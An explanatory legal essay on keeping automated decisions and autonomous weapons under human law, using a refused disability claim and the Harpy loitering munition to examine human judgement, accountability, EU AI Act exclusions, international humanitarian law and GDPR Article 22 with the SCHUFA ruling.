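# Keeping automated decisions and autonomous weapons under human law

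## Machine decisions and the people whom the law binds

Governments, firms and armies now use computer systems to make decisions that the law used to leave to people, such as who receives a payment or which object a weapon strikes. Legislators and diplomats have mostly responded with some version of the principle that a machine's decision stays under human law. This principle can be called legal subordination. Few governments reject it outright, but it combines several demands, and a government can accept some while rejecting the rest. As a result, many arguments about machine decisions concern only one of these demands.

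### A refused benefit and a radar-hunting drone

In a fictional but ordinary case, a woman applies to a public agency for disability benefits. She fills in a form about how far she can walk, whether she can cook a meal and how often she needs help at night. A computer system converts her answers into points, compares the total with a threshold and sends her a letter of refusal. In the explanatory report to its convention on artificial intelligence, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, listed uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. It put the distribution of welfare benefits first, ahead of credit checks, recruitment and border control.

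The military case is Harpy, a real weapon made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys it by flying into it and exploding. A crew launches Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship, and the aircraft then searches for an enemy air-defence radar, identifies it and attacks. IAI advertises that the crew needs no prior intelligence on where the target is, and its brochure, *HARPY* (2025), markets the weapon as "fire and forget" and fully autonomous. It is less certain how armies have used it. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and wrote that it remained unclear whether anyone had fielded systems such as Harpy in an autonomous mode.

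### Automated, autonomous, and the part left to a person

People tend to call the benefit system automated and the munition autonomous. In common technical use, an automated system carries out steps that its designers fixed in advance, while an autonomous one chooses its course in response to what its sensors register. Bode and Watts describe this distinction as often poorly defined and politically contested. Harpy, for example, is hard to classify. If its seeker only compares incoming signals with a stored list of radar types, it follows fixed rules as strictly as the points system does. The uncertainty comes from the surroundings, because the crew does not know which radars will be switched on that afternoon, or where.

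Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence either. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the munitions in their catalogue, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. The benefit system may also be too simple to count as AI. The Council of Europe's drafters distinguished AI from traditional software that runs on rules written solely by people, and a table of points with a threshold could well be software of that kind. An automated decision is any decision about a person or thing that a computer system produces, whether or not someone reviews it later, so the claimant would still have received one.

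The usual definitions of autonomous weapons are based on what the operator no longer does, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The international lawyer Elliot Winter quotes this definition in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 commentary for JURIST. Nearly 130 states agreed on their own definition in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

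How much the operator still does is a matter of degree. Three arrangements come up again and again.

| The person's part | Disability benefit | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each decision | A caseworker reads the file and signs every refusal before the letter goes out | An operator sees the proposed target on a screen and authorises the strike |
| Supervises and can stop the system | A manager watches the refusals go out and can suspend them | An operator follows the aircraft over a datalink and can call off an attack |
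| Only sets the system going | The agency switches the system on and nobody looks at single cases | A crew launches the aircraft and takes no further part |

Engineers and soldiers speak of a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but real systems mix these arrangements. According to Bode and Watts, makers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator to authorise the strike, who can also abort it if conditions change. Harpy is the well-known exception. Contributors to the debate also differ on how much power to intervene a person should have. In a survey cited in Winter's JURIST commentary, Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University found that some asked for the ability to cancel or modify an attack, others for enough time to deliberate, and others for direct control of the weapon at all times.

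Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who came to the subject from self-driving cars, argued in *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016) that casual talk of loops and control does more harm than good. Controlling something can mean checking it or commandeering it. When told that a vehicle is under control, an engineer thinks of sensors and actuators in a feedback loop, while a lawyer thinks of a grant of authority, such as a principal gives an agent. The engineers who defined the levels of driving automation avoided the word for this reason and instead specified what the driver and the system each do at every level.

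Smith's most useful example comes from road traffic law. Two treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, which worried European governments once cars began to drive themselves. States amended one of the treaties, and the amendment suggests that a driver who can override the system or switch it off still counts as able to control the car. But Smith pointed out that being able to control something is different from actually controlling it. A manager might have the power to suspend any automated refusal, yet have suspended none in five years. An organisation chart would show that she has this power, but not whether she has ever used her judgement.

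Smith also pointed out that a machine can restrain a person, which reverses their usual roles. For example, a weapon might be built not to fire inside an electronic boundary around a hospital, even if the soldier wants it to. In principle, either the person or the machine could block an attack, so it would need both an informed human decision and the machine's authorization.

A person who only starts a system still decides something. The commander who launches Harpy chooses the area, the hour and the kind of target, but not which radar the aircraft hits or when. The officials who switch on the points system have decided how many points a sleepless night is worth, but have decided nothing about the individual claimant. Much of the law on machine decisions depends on whether a general decision, made earlier and by someone further away, can take the place of a decision about the particular case.

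### Four claims that can come apart

Legal subordination comprises four claims:

1. The law applies whatever tool people use.
2. Its duties fall on people and institutions.
3. A person must judge certain matters.
4. A person or institution must answer for the result.

The least controversial of these is that the law applies whatever tool is used. If a statute grants a benefit to anyone who cannot walk fifty metres, refusing it to such a person is unlawful, whether a clerk or a computer produced the refusal. The Council of Europe's drafters built their convention on this idea. They meant to make sure that each state's existing human rights obligations also govern what people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, without creating new rights. States also agree that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported from the talks in Geneva.

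According to the same report, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, gave the usual view that the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The state that sends a munition can therefore breach a treaty, as can the officer, but the munition itself cannot.

The demand for human judgement goes further, because it concerns how people reach a decision as well as whether the outcome is lawful. Its scope is unsettled, since "certain matters" might mean whether a claimant's pain is severe, or whether the expected civilian deaths from a strike are too many. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all parties drafts the texts, and its *Rolling Text* (2025) contains a negotiated form of the demand, calling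 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Smith separates prospective responsibility, which is an obligation, from retrospective responsibility, which is liability for the result. The two are easy to confuse because whoever has one usually has the other. But an agency may have a duty to test its software and still be immune from suit if it never does.

Suppose the claimant appeals. A tribunal finds that the points system took no account of her nights, overturns the refusal and orders the agency to pay what it owes. The law applied, and the agency bore the duty and answered for its mistake. But no person had judged anything about her when the refusal letter went out. Anyone who finds this acceptable can drop the demand for human judgement and still endorse the rest of legal subordination. Those who think the agency wronged her anyway, by turning her down before any person had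 looked at her case, are defending that demand for its own sake and must explain what it adds to a good appeal.

A strike can also go wrong in the opposite way, when a person judges the target but nobody is held responsible for the mistake. For example, an operator sees a radar on the screen, checks it against the target list and approves the attack. The radar turns out to have served a civilian airport. The operator had no reason to doubt the display, the commander had trusted the test results, and the manufacturer had delivered what the contract specified. An inquiry finds nobody at fault, and the state pays nothing.

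Governments exploit these gaps. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to the official who presided over a United Nations meeting the following week. Turkey nevertheless put on record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. On that reading, a person must be involved at a given step only if the existing law of war already requires one. Some scholars doubt that it does. Winter cites Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rule in the law of war that necessarily rules out some reliance on machines. A state can therefore sincerely insist that the law applies to its weapons and still deny that a person must judge each attack.

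### Etzioni's rule

An early and much plainer version of the principle came from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a September 2017 New York Times article, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed three rules to improve on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's robots must not harm people, but Etzioni objected that nobody knows what counts as harm. He thought the law was more concrete, so his first rule subjects every AI system to "the full gamut of laws that apply to its human operator". The rule covers private, corporate and government systems. His examples of what it would forbid include stock manipulation, cars that drive through red lights, FBI software that entraps people and weapons that violate treaties.

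Etzioni's rule clearly means that the law applies whatever tool a person uses. It also means that people must answer for the result, since he wanted "My A.I. did it" to be no excuse. He later wrote in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that whoever owns, operates or builds the system is responsible and at fault. If a driverless car crashes, its owner is immediately responsible, and the manufacturer shares responsibility to the extent that a defect caused the accident.

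Etzioni's rule does not require human judgement. A car that stops at every red light satisfies it with nobody at the wheel, and so would a benefit system that applied the statute correctly without ever showing a file to a caseworker. He also wanted an "off switch" on every AI system and opposed AI weapons altogether, but he stated these as separate demands. An off switch lets a person stop a machine but does not oblige anyone to think about a particular case.

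Etzioni's wording also leaves unclear whom the law addresses. In a letter he sent to the New York Times and later posted as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Bill Hibbard took the rule to mean that AI "must obey laws that apply to humans", which puts the duty to obey on the machine. Etzioni's mention of owners and builders suggests that the duty falls on people. Still, Hibbard's reading is natural, and it anticipates later proposals for law-following AI, meaning systems that would themselves refuse to do what would be unlawful for a person.

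Etzioni was inconsistent about how much new law his rule needs. In 2017 he wanted to amend the common law so that people could no longer plead that their system did something they could not understand or anticipate. In the later piece he was content to rely on a well-developed body of existing law to settle whether the owner or the manufacturer was to blame. The difference matters most when a machine surprises its operator, because much existing law excuses people for harm they could not have foreseen.

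### Why soldiers and civil servants have different rules

Under Etzioni's rule, the law that governs a machine depends on who operates it. A welfare agency and an air force answer to very different laws, and legislators have kept the two apart in new rules for AI. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems in so far as public bodies or private companies market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's markup of the amendments of July 2026, shows this exclusion unchanged.

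*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military and national security uses of AI. The first is that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU's founding treaty. The second, which applies to defence, is that international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason is about who has the power to legislate, so it would hold even if the Act suited armies perfectly. The second is about whether the Act's rules are suitable, since rules for putting a product on the market are a poor fit for a battlefield.

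Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose, so it can cover one use of a program and not another. Suppose a company makes software that recognises vehicles in aerial images. If the company sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply. If the army lends it to a civilian rescue service, the rescue service must make sure that the software complies. If the company sells it to both the police and the army, the company must comply, though the army's own use remains exempt. The line is harder to draw for security than for defence. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, the exclusion dates from the final stage of the negotiations, and national security, which the Act leaves out, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it covers.

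The Council of Europe's convention leaves out "matters relating to national defence" because the organisation's founding statute, from which the drafters took the phrase, puts defence outside its remit. The drafters therefore had no mandate to write rules for weapons. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights treaties. The convention has little force so far. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified, and no date of entry into force.

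Neither exclusion puts military machines beyond the law. The Council of Europe's drafters wrote expressly that international law continues to cover defence uses of AI. The exclusions do mean that the two running cases go to different institutions, with different vocabularies and remedies. A tribunal can reverse a refusal and order back payment, so civilian law can leave some of its checks until after the decision. The law of war has to make most of its checks before the launch, because nobody can reverse a strike.

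That law, international humanitarian law (IHL), governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The GGE's draft text allows the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with these rules. It also prohibits such weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regards as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Some of these rules are harder to meet with Harpy than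 others. A radar signal is fair evidence of a radar, which helps with distinction, but the people who choose the area have to find out who lives next to the antenna because the signal carries no information about that.

Critics of the requirement to keep machines under human law raise three objections. The first is that human oversight fails because people who watch over a machine come to accept its errors, and their control becomes, in Bode and Watts's words, "more nominal than meaningful". The second is that nobody can be held to account when a machine causes harm that no individual intended or could have foreseen. The third is that the requirement cannot be met in practice, especially in war. Technology leaders warned the United Nations, in a letter that Etzioni quoted in Communications of the ACM, that wars could be fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

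## Arguments for and against reserving decisions to people

All three objections concern whether people can keep a machine's decisions under law, not why a person should judge at all if a machine would be right more often. Defenders of human judgement usually appeal to the dignity of the person affected, the discretion that legal standards call for, the legitimacy of coercive power, or the need for someone who can answer for a decision. Their opponents reply that a claimant or a civilian needs a lawful decision above all, and that machines may eventually decide lawfully more often than people do.

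### If machines made half as many mistakes

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought autonomous weapons before the Human Rights Council in a 2013 report. He argued that machines should not have power over life and death, but he also fairly set out the case for such weapons. Robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic, prejudice or fear. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to stay alive, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Proponents say that such a machine need only be better than the soldiers it replaces, who do not always behave well. Some add that armies would then have a duty to use it, just as some human rights groups have said that armies should use "smart" bombs where they have them.

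Heyns also worried that robots would make war too easy, because a government that risks none of its own soldiers needs less public support. He cited a counterargument from the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who said that drones and high-altitude bombing also spare the attacker's soldiers, so the same objection would apply to them. In reply, Heyns doubted that the word "war" still fits a conflict in which one side bears no risk. He added that even if each conflict killed fewer people, more frequent conflicts could kill more in total.

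The most thorough case against reserving civilian decisions to people is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a general justification for such a right and found none. As he reads American constitutional law, due process requires a procedure that keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some of the people they convict will be innocent. Someone whom a machine wrongly refuses should therefore ask whether the system was flawed, since a person might have made more such mistakes. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover sound training data, privacy, equality and due process. He would still not let machines decide questions that have a moral component or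 nothing measurable to predict.

Suppose a machine makes half as many unlawful errors as people do. If caseworkers would wrongly decide 100 of 1,000 disability claims, the machine would wrongly decide 50. If soldiers would unlawfully kill 20 people over a campaign, an autonomous weapon would unlawfully kill 10.

This assumption removes much of the usual case against autonomous weapons. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection is that the weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) relies partly on similar predictions, such as that a machine would misread a person's tone of voice or facial expression. These predictions may be right about a particular weapon, but better engineering could prove them wrong.

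Even so, switching to the machine could leave some people worse off, because the 50 claimants it gets wrong may not be among the 100 the caseworkers get wrong. If only ten claimants are in both groups, the switch spares 90 people a wrong decision but causes one for 40 others whom a caseworker would have treated correctly.

Defining an error is also a problem. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on data that can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. An agency might turn "needs substantial help at night" into a number of wakings. Its software could then count wakings perfectly and still refuse people the legislature meant to help. So the experiment makes sense only if somebody, presumably a court, can recognise an unlawful decision without consulting the software.

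### Dignity

Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon might be inherently wrong even if it obeyed the law of war and saved lives overall. He believed that whoever takes a life must deliberate about it and take responsibility for the death. A machine cannot do this, because it has no morals and is not mortal. In his view, using one therefore wrongs the people it kills, including enemy soldiers whom a human soldier could lawfully have shot. Heyns called this an overriding consideration that no level of technical competence could outweigh.

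The philosopher Peter Asaro made a legal version of the argument. According to Heyns, Asaro reads the law of war as implicitly requiring a human being to decide to use lethal force. On this reading, any death without such a decision is arbitrary and so violates the right to life, however carefully engineers built the weapon. More recently, Human Rights Watch has argued that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life because they are not alive, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

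Eliav Lieblich, a law professor who himself opposes autonomous weapons, argued that this position awkwardly commits its defenders to preferring more deaths to fewer only because a machine is involved. In the same presentation to diplomats in Geneva, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016), he complained that they do not explain why dignity and due process matter in war, where soldiers may kill without a hearing. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates knows nothing about the people there, yet few would say that every shell violates their dignity.

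Heyns answered that soldiers sometimes do better than the law demands. They are capable of depravity but also of grace, and he argued that an army of machines built to meet the legal minimum would give up any hope of grace. Shany and Shereshevsky make this argument more precise in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* (2025). The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters but generally does not require them, and armies often use less force than it allows because a soldier feels pity, a government hopes for reconciliation, or somebody hesitates for no clear reason. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would raise violence to the legal limit.

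Suppose that in the experiment soldiers have 100 enemy fighters lawfully in their sights and kill 70 of them, while the weapon kills all 100. If the soldiers also kill 20 people unlawfully and the weapon kills 10, the soldiers kill 90 people in total and the weapon kills 110. The weapon halves the unlawful deaths but kills more people overall, and that increase would not show up in a measure of legal compliance alone.

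Shany and Shereshevsky also see a loss of dignity in the use of autonomous weapons. In their view, a life with dignity includes the sense that one's fate is not wholly settled from outside, and people can keep that sense when a soldier might decide not to fire. They admit that engineers might one day build weapons that sometimes refrain from firing. They also accept that a weapon extremely successful at reducing suffering could be worth the loss of dignity, though they give no figure for how successful it would have to be. They would be satisfied with a human operator who could decline a target that software recommends, even if outside pressures constrained the choice.

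Showing that a machine would halve the errors cannot refute Heyns's absolute version, because he rules out such comparisons. But anyone who holds that version must justify it to the families of ten civilians whom a machine would have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky's version is easier to defend because it treats the loss of choice as a serious harm that saving enough lives could outweigh.

Dignity is a weaker reason for keeping a caseworker. A refusal can be humiliating, but so can an interview with an official. Huq suggests that people on welfare, who often face stigma, might find it less painful to deal with software. He mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

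### Discretion

Many legal standards use words such as "reasonable" or "excessive", which nobody can apply without looking at the circumstances. Heyns observed that lawyers explain the rule of proportionality in terms of common sense, good faith and what a reasonable military commander would do. Benvenisti and Lieblich (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, built a legal argument on this need for judgement. In Lieblich's Geneva version, it runs as follows:

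1. A state that uses force against individuals in war exercises executive power over them, much as a public agency does.
2. Whoever exercises executive power must consider each case in light of the law's purpose and the interests of those affected, and must not settle the outcome in advance.
3. A machine that follows algorithms written beforehand cannot consider a case afresh.
4. A state that leaves the final decision to kill to such a machine therefore breaches its duty.

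The first premise is the most surprising, because lawyers long treated war as a struggle between whole nations. Lieblich replies that most wars now pit a strong army against armed groups in failing states. He argues that civilians there have no effective government to protect them and the attacker decides their fate, so the attacker owes them some of the duties a government owes its own people. He cites a treaty rule requiring armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which he reads as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.

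Lieblich's opponents answer that people do exercise discretion, only earlier. The programmers decide how the weapon will respond to different situations, and the commander decides whether to launch it. Lieblich thinks this restates the problem, since the duty is to judge the case at hand. He argues that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not judged the attack, while a weapon she can predict exactly is too simple to apply the law's complicated standards. Programming the weapon to freeze in difficult situations would not help either, because recognising a difficult situation also takes discretion.

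The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. A weapon that attacks enemy radars far out at sea may be simple and predictable, and the commander may have good reason to believe that no civilians are nearby, so its use would require little judgment. Lieblich answers that even a battlefield without civilians requires some discretion, such as noticing that a soldier is wounded and out of the fight. Heyns took a less absolute view. He thought a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

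*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends a related idea in civilian settings. Binns calls it individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can do this. For example, a disability claimant might have an unusual condition that lets her walk fifty metres on most days but makes her dangerously likely to fall. Even if no previous claimant resembled her, a caseworker could still understand why the usual questions don't capture her difficulties.

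Huq answers that discretion has no role where the law itself is a fixed rule, such as a numerical speed limit, because unusual facts make no legal difference. He adds that people also generalise, that a machine can take in facts about an individual, and that discretion may produce unequal treatment. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and warns that individual justice itself becomes unequal if only some people's cases receive human judgement.

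Huq allows that a narrower form of the argument may hold. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that it is blue now, but a friend looking at it knows. If the screen were not blue, only the friend's belief would change. Huq thinks this difference matters when the state blames somebody for a past act, because people who are punished for resembling offenders gain nothing by behaving well. He sees no such problem with predictions, which account for most of the state's present uses of machine learning. The problem would be serious for any system that marked a man as a fighter because his phone calls resembled those of fighters.

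A machine that reliably made half as many errors as people in applying "excessive" would undercut one of Lieblich's two justifications for the duty. He says that rigid, predetermined decisions turn out badly over the long run in a complex world, and such a machine would show that they need not. That would leave his other justification, that considering someone's case is a way of respecting her, and his argument would become a version of the one about dignity. He also limits his argument to machines that cannot exercise true discretion. His picture of pre-programmed algorithms fits many newer systems less well, because they learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, though it is debatable whether what they do amounts to discretion.

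### Legitimacy

Governments justify coercion partly by who carries it out. A judge holds an office created by law, a soldier acts under orders, and a minister can lose the next election. A machine holds no office, and voters cannot remove it. On this view, a refusal or killing that no authorised person decided on is an illegitimate use of force, even if the outcome is correct. Heyns noted that the Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to be "commanded by a person". That wording supports a human chain of command, but it does not obviously require the commander to choose each target.

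Defenders of automated decisions can argue that a machine gets its authority through institutions. A parliament may authorise the points system by statute, a minister may approve the software, and voters may remove the minister. Few people consider speed cameras illegitimate because they have sworn no oath. A machine is also in some ways easier to remove than a judge, since an official can switch it off. Huq was not persuaded by the further claim that the law earns citizens' allegiance only by letting them take part in decisions about them, but he conceded that he could not fully refute it without a complete theory of the state's legitimacy.

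But the power to switch a machine off is of little use to an official who does not know what it is deciding. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) examines a proposal that software should replace appellate judges instead of assisting them. These judges often have to settle what a law means. If software did this, the people who built and trained it might end up settling disputed points of law, perhaps without noticing. They would have no public authority to do so, because the minister who signed the contract for the software would not have authorised its interpretation of the statute.

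Human officials also restrain a government because it needs their cooperation. Heyns feared that states would use robots to suppress protests and domestic enemies, and he repeated the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Huq concedes that machines make state power easier to use, so requiring a person's involvement can usefully limit it. He thinks there might even be an obligation to keep a person involved with lethal drones, if this reduced their use without seriously harming the war effort.

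None of this depends on the error rate, because a government could write an oppressive law and apply it with half as many mistakes. The legitimacy argument therefore remains strong in the experiment, but it does not show that a person must decide every disability claim. It supports requiring clear legal authority for the system, officials who understand the system well enough to stop it, and enough human participation that those in power cannot act alone.

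### Answerability

People who suffer a wrong want to know why it happened and who is to blame. If a program caused the harm, deleting the program punishes nobody. Heyns argued that a robot cannot bear responsibility because it has no moral agency, and that the law deters less when there is no prospect of accountability. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but points out that they can understand the consequences and live with them.

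One reply is that a person or institution behind the machine can be held responsible for what it does. Heyns himself suggested that states might assign responsibility before using a weapon, install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use. Whether existing law always allows someone to be held responsible is a separate question.

Huq is also sceptical of the demand for reasons. Officials often act without explaining why, as when police officers stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He argues that machine decisions rest on reasons because developers choose the data and the aim long before anyone applies. In the disability case, this can make an automated decision more transparent than a person's. If a letter states that the claimant scored 11 points and needed 12, she has something definite to dispute. She may have much less to dispute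 if the decision came from a learned model that weighs thousands of factors, and the developers' general reasons for building the model will not explain why her claim was refused.

Huq is wary even of individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines an appeals process for school grades that mostly wealthy parents use. If they persuade fallible reviewers to raise low marks that were correct, the process adds errors. He would put more effort into checking and improving the tool as a whole. That might well help future claimants, but it does not repay someone who has already wrongly lost a benefit.

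Answerability passes the test easily, because the machine in the experiment still wrongs 50 claimants and kills ten people unlawfully. They or their families need someone to explain the decision, correct it or pay compensation. An agency can do this even if no person judged the case beforehand, as happened with the claimant who won her appeal. A defender who says a person must also judge the case would have to argue that nobody can fairly answer for a decision that no person made. Heyns, who thought that someone must feel the weight of each death, came close to saying this about killing, but the claim is much less plausible for a miscounted points total.

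### Taking the civilian right into the use of force

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and no real human involvement. It seems to follow that a state may not kill by machine alone if a bank may not refuse a loan that way. Lieblich used an earlier version of this right, from a 1995 European directive, to accuse governments of a double standard. He argued that states owe enemy civilians at least a minimum of the respect they owe their own citizens, so states that protect their citizens from computerised decisions can hardly impose such decisions on others.

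In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Palermo, Mauri (2019) examined whether the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions could ban autonomous weapons outright when used outside armed conflict, for example by police. He reasoned that an unconditional right would make the weapons unlawful, because nobody could intervene in the split second before they fire. But the right allows exceptions where the law authorises the decision and adequately safeguards the person's rights, and a state might meet both conditions. The EU's data protection regulation also does not apply this rule to law enforcement. Mauri warned against "rash and far-fetched analogies" between credit scoring and lethal force.

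He kept a more modest requirement, which he called legibility. People must be able to find out beforehand when a weapon may use lethal force, and the authorities must be able to explain afterwards how it came to fire. Both follow from the right to life, which requires clear rules on police firearms and an investigation that can show whether a killing was justified. He based his argument for a complete ban on human dignity, although he acknowledged that human rights treaties use the term in many ways without defining it, and that international law does not seem to contain a separate right to dignity.

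Mauri may have given up the civilian right too quickly. Its exceptions are tolerable largely because a claimant can contest a refusal and ask a person to review it, which is impossible for someone a weapon has killed. A state could still offer safeguards such as strict testing and narrow rules of use, but to give the target the same protection as a loan applicant, it would need a person to review the decision before the weapon fired.

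## The civilian right to a human decision and the duty of oversight

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, protects the loan applicant. The article, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, was adopted in 2016 and gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The EU's AI Act instead requires organisations to put competent people in charge of a high-risk system as a whole, whether or not anyone has complained about a particular result.

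Suppose a self-employed decorator applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 loan to replace his van. The bank asks a credit agency how likely he is to repay, and the agency's software returns a score. The score falls just below the bank's cut-off, so the bank's software refuses the loan within seconds. Whether and when a person has to look at his application depends on where he lives and how courts interpret a few short phrases in the law.

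### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, a machine alone makes it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The last condition is usually the easiest to settle. Refusing someone a disability benefit has a legal effect, because the statute entitles anyone who meets its conditions to the money. Nobody has a legal right to a bank loan, but being refused one can do as much harm, and the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Online advertisements rarely have such an effect.

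The word "solely" causes more trouble, because an organisation could try to escape the article by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they revised in 2018. In their view, a person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber. Uber had deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic.

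Even a solely automated decision is lawful under three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
- The person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception is the most natural one for a bank to rely on. The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly in their guidelines, so a firm cannot use this exception if less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. A bank that receives fifty applications a week would struggle to show that it needs software to decide alone, because clerks could read them, but a bank that receives fifty thousand has a better argument. Consent is doubtful if the bank offers no other way to apply.

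An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by statute, the article requires only "suitable measures" and lists none. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these measures "may include" a right to human intervention. This looser wording affects the disability claimant more than the decorator, since a public agency normally acts under a statute (which may also limit how far it can delegate its powers). But her answers are health data, and the GDPR allows software alone to make decisions based on such data only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

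Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions or only gives people a right they can invoke, a question Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) examined in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it is a prohibition, the bank must qualify for an exception before it starts using the software, whereas if it is only a right to object, the bank can refuse thousands of people automatically and has to respond only to the few who know enough to object.

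### When a credit score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had its first chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only sent information to lenders, who chose whom to accept.

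This argument would have left OQ with nobody to question. SCHUFA denied making a decision, although it knew how the score had been calculated. The lender, which had made a decision, did not know this and could point to any employee who had handled the application as proof that the decision was not solely automated.

The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score, so the score affected OQ at least significantly. An agency therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in granting, carrying out or ending a contract. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explained in *CJEU confirms preparatory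 acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must now comply with Article 22, as well as the lender.

The Court also settled the dispute that Thouvenin and colleagues had described by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. It interpreted the "suitable measures" for decisions under a statute as including at least human intervention and a chance to contest the result. This goes further than the article's wording and than the Irish regulator, which used the word "may".

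SCHUFA widened the law considerably but did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses almost everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it. This is much less certain if the bank also examines the decorator's tax returns and sometimes lends to people with worse scores. The Court did not set a percentage, and an applicant would find it hard to prove one, because only the bank knows how often it departs from the score.

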